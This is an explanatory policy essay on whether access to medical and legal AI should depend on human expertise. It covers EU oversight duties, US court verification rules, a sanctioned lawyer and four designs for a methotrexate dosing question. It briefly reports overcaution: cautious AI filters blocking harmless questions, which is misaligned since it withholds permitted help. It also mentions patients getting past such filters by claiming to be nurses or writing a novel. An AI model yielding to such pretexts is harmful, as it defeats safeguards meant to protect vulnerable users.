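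When a system identifies people by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must generally confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, according to Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations*. This will help most if the two people look at the evidence separately.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by existing EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

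The law also doesn't name a qualification, so a hospital has to decide whether a nurse, a junior doctor or a specialist is competent to oversee a particular system. This is sensible because the skill required depends on the errors the system makes, and a fixed list of job titles would soon be out of date. But it makes the requirement hard to enforce. For example, a hospital could appoint someone who has the right title but no time to look at the output.

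The same regulation weakened a broader duty to make users more skilled. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", which is closer to tool experience than to domain expertise. They now have to support its development, but the European Union states that they don't have to guarantee a particular level for any individual. It cites the burden on smaller companies as one reason. The AI Act also doesn't impose the oversight duties on people who use AI for personal purposes, so it doesn't require someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine at home to be competent or to find someone who is.

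### Any human, or a lawyer

American courts increasingly require people to check AI output, but most of the rules apply equally to experts and laypeople. On 20 November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, posted a rule requiring both lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). From the start of 2027, the court can respond to violations by disregarding the affected argument, striking the document, dismissing the appeal or imposing a financial penalty.

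Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a similar duty for lawyers and self-represented litigants in that state. JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* reports that the federal court there first imposed a duty on self-represented litigants, then decided to extend it to everyone, including lawyers. Extending the duty to lawyers is the opposite of an expertise requirement, and it makes sense because licensed lawyers also cite invented cases in their filings.

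A common objection is that such rules add nothing. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* points out that courts can already punish anyone who signs an unverified filing, and did so in *Mata*. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers made this argument, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). The Tenth Circuit's clerk accepted that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court kept seeing filings that nobody had properly checked. The rule is too new for anyone to know whether a certificate will remind tired lawyers to look up the cases or become a formality.

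One rule for everybody works well for bounded checks. A tenant can look up a case and compare a quotation with the original. But under the September draft of the Tenth Circuit's rule, as InternetUA describes it, filers would also certify that a human had verified the legal analysis. A tenant could read the argument three times, sign that certification honestly, and still have missed a concession that loses the case.

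Courts also disagree about who must check AI output. A Colorado federal judge's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* accepts review by "the filer or another human". The California Court of Appeal was stricter in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a July 2026 decision quoted at length in Reason. A lawyer named Floyd had used AI to add material to a brief during breaks in another trial. He asked his paralegal to verify it, but she thought he had already done so, and the brief went to the court with made-up quotations.

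The judges held that Floyd's plan would have been inadequate even without the misunderstanding. Guidance from the State Bar of California calls for a lawyer to review AI output, and a lawyer has a duty to read the cases a brief relies on. The judges ordered Floyd to pay $1,500.

A paralegal could have caught these errors by opening the opinions, so they don't show that the check needed a lawyer's training. But the judges also noted a warning sign that only Floyd could have seen. The quotations stated exactly the principle he wanted, one of them supposedly from the California Supreme Court, yet he hadn't found them when he researched the same question for the trial court. Someone who knows the field can suspect a source because it is too convenient and look up that citation first, while a paralegal might check every quotation without that suspicion.

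The rule also makes one named person responsible. Floyd and his paralegal each believed the other had done the work, a misunderstanding that is less likely if the lawyer has to read the cases personally. This benefit would exist even if lawyers were no better than paralegals at finding errors.

### Does a licence predict the catch rate?

A licence is the easiest expertise requirement to administer because somebody else has already tested the holder. OpenEvidence, for example, an AI tool that answers medical questions from published research, gives American health professionals full access once they verify their status, usually with the identification number that the government issues to healthcare providers. The number shows that someone is a registered provider, but a registered dermatologist might still miss a wrong dose of a heart drug.

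Experiments suggest that a licence only loosely predicts how often its holder catches AI errors. Physicians seemed to resist wrong advice better than laypeople in the experiment on skin images, but the radiologists in the mammogram experiment differed widely among themselves. A licence should matter most for errors that take domain expertise to see, but it can't show whether the holder will have time to check the AI's work.

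Even if a licence predicts competence fairly well, requiring one can exclude more capable people than it admits, because most people have no licence. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a medical AI tool and 100 of them are licensed. If 60 percent of the licensed people and 15 percent of the others would catch a dangerous error, a licence rule admits 60 capable people and excludes 135. It also admits 40 licensed people who would miss the error. These figures are made up, but the result is the same whenever the unlicensed group is large enough. A parent who has managed a child's diabetes for ten years may know more about insulin than many doctors, but has no licence to show it.

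### The cost of exclusion

An expertise requirement would most hurt people without a lawyer or a doctor, and there are many of them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in American state courts each year involve at least one self-represented party. More than a decade ago, 98 percent of tenants in New York eviction cases had no lawyer. New York City has since started paying for lawyers for many tenants, but self-representation remains normal in much of the country.

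Lou and Shin also make a strong argument that AI is most dangerous for these people. Laypeople leave out important facts, bury others in a long story and start from popular misconceptions about the law. All of these make an AI system more likely to make mistakes, and laypeople are the least able to notice them. Someone who believes a common legal myth may also be especially inclined to trust an answer that agrees with it.

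Better models might not help less expert users much. Lou and Shin cite research in which training models to reason better made them about 24 percent worse on average at declining to answer when they should. Lou and Shin also suspect that AI could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, because lawyers know what to tell the model. Their own experiment is weak evidence for this. They added typing mistakes and irrelevant descriptions of scenery to 100 law-exam questions and tested three small, older OpenAI models, which generally became less accurate. Newer systems could instead narrow the gap by asking better questions, as the hospital chatbot PreA did with patients in China.

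Letting laypeople use AI also creates work for others. Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits* reports that the volume of AI-assisted filings by self-represented litigants continues to increase, and courts and opponents have to deal with them. Some of that work is worthwhile, because some filings will be well-founded claims that people could not have written before. But a court could reasonably want to discourage filings that a layperson can generate in ten minutes and an opponent needs ten hours to answer.

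None of this shows that exclusion would help, because a tenant who loses access to AI doesn't gain a lawyer. The effect depends on what people do instead. Suppose 1,000 patients have a question about a medicine, and 3 percent of those who ask an AI system make a harmful decision. If the system refuses to answer, some ask a pharmacist, and 1 percent of them make a harmful decision. Of the rest, two-thirds search the web or find another chatbot, and 5 percent of them make a harmful decision. The remaining third guess, and 10 percent of them make a harmful decision.

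| Share who ask a pharmacist | Harmful decisions with access to AI | Harmful decisions without access |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 | 44 |
| 65% | 30 | 30 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 |

In this example, the restriction reduces harm only if more than about 65 percent of the patients reach a pharmacist. If the AI system improves until only 2 percent of its users make a harmful decision, that share rises to about 82 percent. At 1 percent, excluding people can't reduce harm, because asking the AI is as safe as asking the pharmacist. So stronger AI can weaken the case for excluding laypeople even if its remaining errors are harder to spot.

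The result depends on AI being better than what people would otherwise use, which isn't always true. In the British trial with lay users, people did no better with 2024 models than with their normal methods, so losing access to those models would have done the average participant little harm. Someone who wants to justify a restriction today would have to repeat that comparison with current models and include people who can't easily see a doctor.

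It is also uncertain where the excluded people would go. Some could turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an identity check. A determined hacker has a strong reason to do this, but a patient with a question about medication probably wouldn't bother, because other general chatbots are easy to find. We don't have good measurements of how many people of either kind switch.

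When a restriction is meant to prevent mistakes, which tool people switch to matters as much as how many switch. A medical AI tool that is open only to clinicians may have better sources than a general chatbot. If patients can't use it, they will ask the general chatbot instead, so the people who most need reliable sources will get the worse ones. The FDA's rules could add to this problem because they depend on what a maker intends its software for. A company that builds a careful tool for patients may face device regulation, while the maker of a general chatbot that patients happen to ask about medicines may not.

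### Four designs for a question about a dose

The designs are easiest to compare using a single case. A patient with arthritis has a new prescription for methotrexate and asks an AI system late in the evening how to take it. Arthritis patients normally take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can kill them. The AI could make two errors. It could say "once a day", which the patient could catch by reading the pharmacy label. Or it could give the right schedule but fail to ask about other medicines, when the patient is also taking trimethoprim, an antibiotic that can make methotrexate much more toxic. The patient has no reason to mention the antibiotic, and nothing in the answer looks wrong.

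The first design lets only clinicians ask the question. A rheumatologist or pharmacist would almost certainly reject "once a day", and would be much more likely than the patient to think of the antibiotic. Licences already exist, so the design is cheap to run, and a professional who ignores an obvious error can face consequences. Companies also have a reason to prefer it, since software for professionals can avoid FDA review.

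But the patient still has the tablets and still needs an answer. If the patient can phone a pharmacist, the restriction may save a life by prompting the call. If not, the patient may guess, or ask a chatbot that doesn't check its users' expertise. The restriction also shuts out people who would have caught the error, such as someone who has taken methotrexate every week for years and is asking about a missed dose. Restricting access makes the most sense for tools that are useless without clinical training, such as one that interprets a scan.

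The second design restricts the task, so anyone can use the AI but it will not work out a personal dose. It could still quote the official instructions for the drug, link to them and tell the patient to ask a pharmacist about anything else. The FDA similarly suggests that software warning professionals about drug interactions should link directly to a trusted, up-to-date source. The patient could then make a bounded check of "once a day" against the label. The system could also ask every methotrexate user about antibiotics, which would catch the second error without requiring expertise from the patient. This design blocks the dangerous request but still lets the patient ask what arthritis is or how to prepare for an appointment.

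However, it is hard to decide which questions to block. A patient who has already taken tablets on three days in a row needs to be told immediately that this is an emergency, but a filter that blocks questions about personal doses might refuse to discuss it. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests that cautious filters will also block harmless questions. Patients can get around a crude filter by saying that they are nurses or that the question is for a novel. The filter also withholds more good advice as AI gets better at working out doses.

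The third design lets the patient ask anything but requires a pharmacist to approve the answer before the patient acts on it, so the patient doesn't need the expertise. A pharmacist with access to the patient's records could see the antibiotic even if neither the patient nor the AI mentioned it. In the trial in China, patients needed no medical training to use PreA because a specialist saw each of them afterwards.

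The main objection is the amount of expert time that review takes. If a service receives 1,000 questions a day and a pharmacist spends two minutes on each, the reviews take about 33 hours, which is more than four full-time pharmacists. If two of the answers contain a dangerous error and pharmacists catch 80 percent of such errors, they spend about 21 hours for each error they stop. At $70 an hour, that is nearly $1,500, a low price for stopping an error that could kill someone but a high one for an error about a vitamin tablet. Pharmacists may also stop reading carefully when only one answer in 500 is dangerous.

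Sign-off is also harder to enforce at home than in court. A judge can reject a brief that no lawyer has reviewed, but nobody can stop a patient from reading an unapproved answer and taking the tablets. The service would therefore have to hold back the answer until a pharmacist had seen it, and a patient who waits an hour may look elsewhere. Sending a pharmacist only the questions about high-risk drugs would greatly reduce the reviewing. If those were 5 percent of the total, the reviews would take less than two hours a day.

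The fourth design admits anyone who passes an error-detection test. Before asking the system about doses, the patient would have to identify the wrong answers in a set with planted errors. This is the only design that measures the ability to detect errors, which is what the restriction is about. It would admit the experienced patient without a licence and turn away a careless doctor. The test might also teach people to check answers, because a patient who has just missed a wrong dosing frequency is more likely to check the next answer against the label.

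A short test would sort people badly, though. If it contains ten errors and people must catch seven to pass, someone who catches 80 percent of errors on average would fail about 12 percent of the time, and someone who catches only half would pass about 17 percent of the time. The test would also need many correct answers, or people could pass by rejecting everything. A longer test would be more accurate, but few people who feel ill in the evening would finish it, and those who read poorly or speak another language would fail more often for reasons unrelated to medicines.

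Passing the test also wouldn't guarantee that a user would check the AI's answers well later. People look harder for errors when they know they are taking a test, and someone who passes on questions about painkillers might still miss errors about methotrexate. Each new model would make different mistakes, so the test would need regular updates. The design suits a hospital or law firm better, which can test the same employees repeatedly on the work they do.

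For the methotrexate question, combining the second and third designs looks better than using any single design. The AI would quote the official schedule to anyone, ask about other medicines, and pass the question to a pharmacist if the answers raised a concern. The patient taking the antibiotic would then reach an expert without having to know that the antibiotic mattered. But this would work only if a pharmacist were on duty that evening, which somebody would have to pay for.
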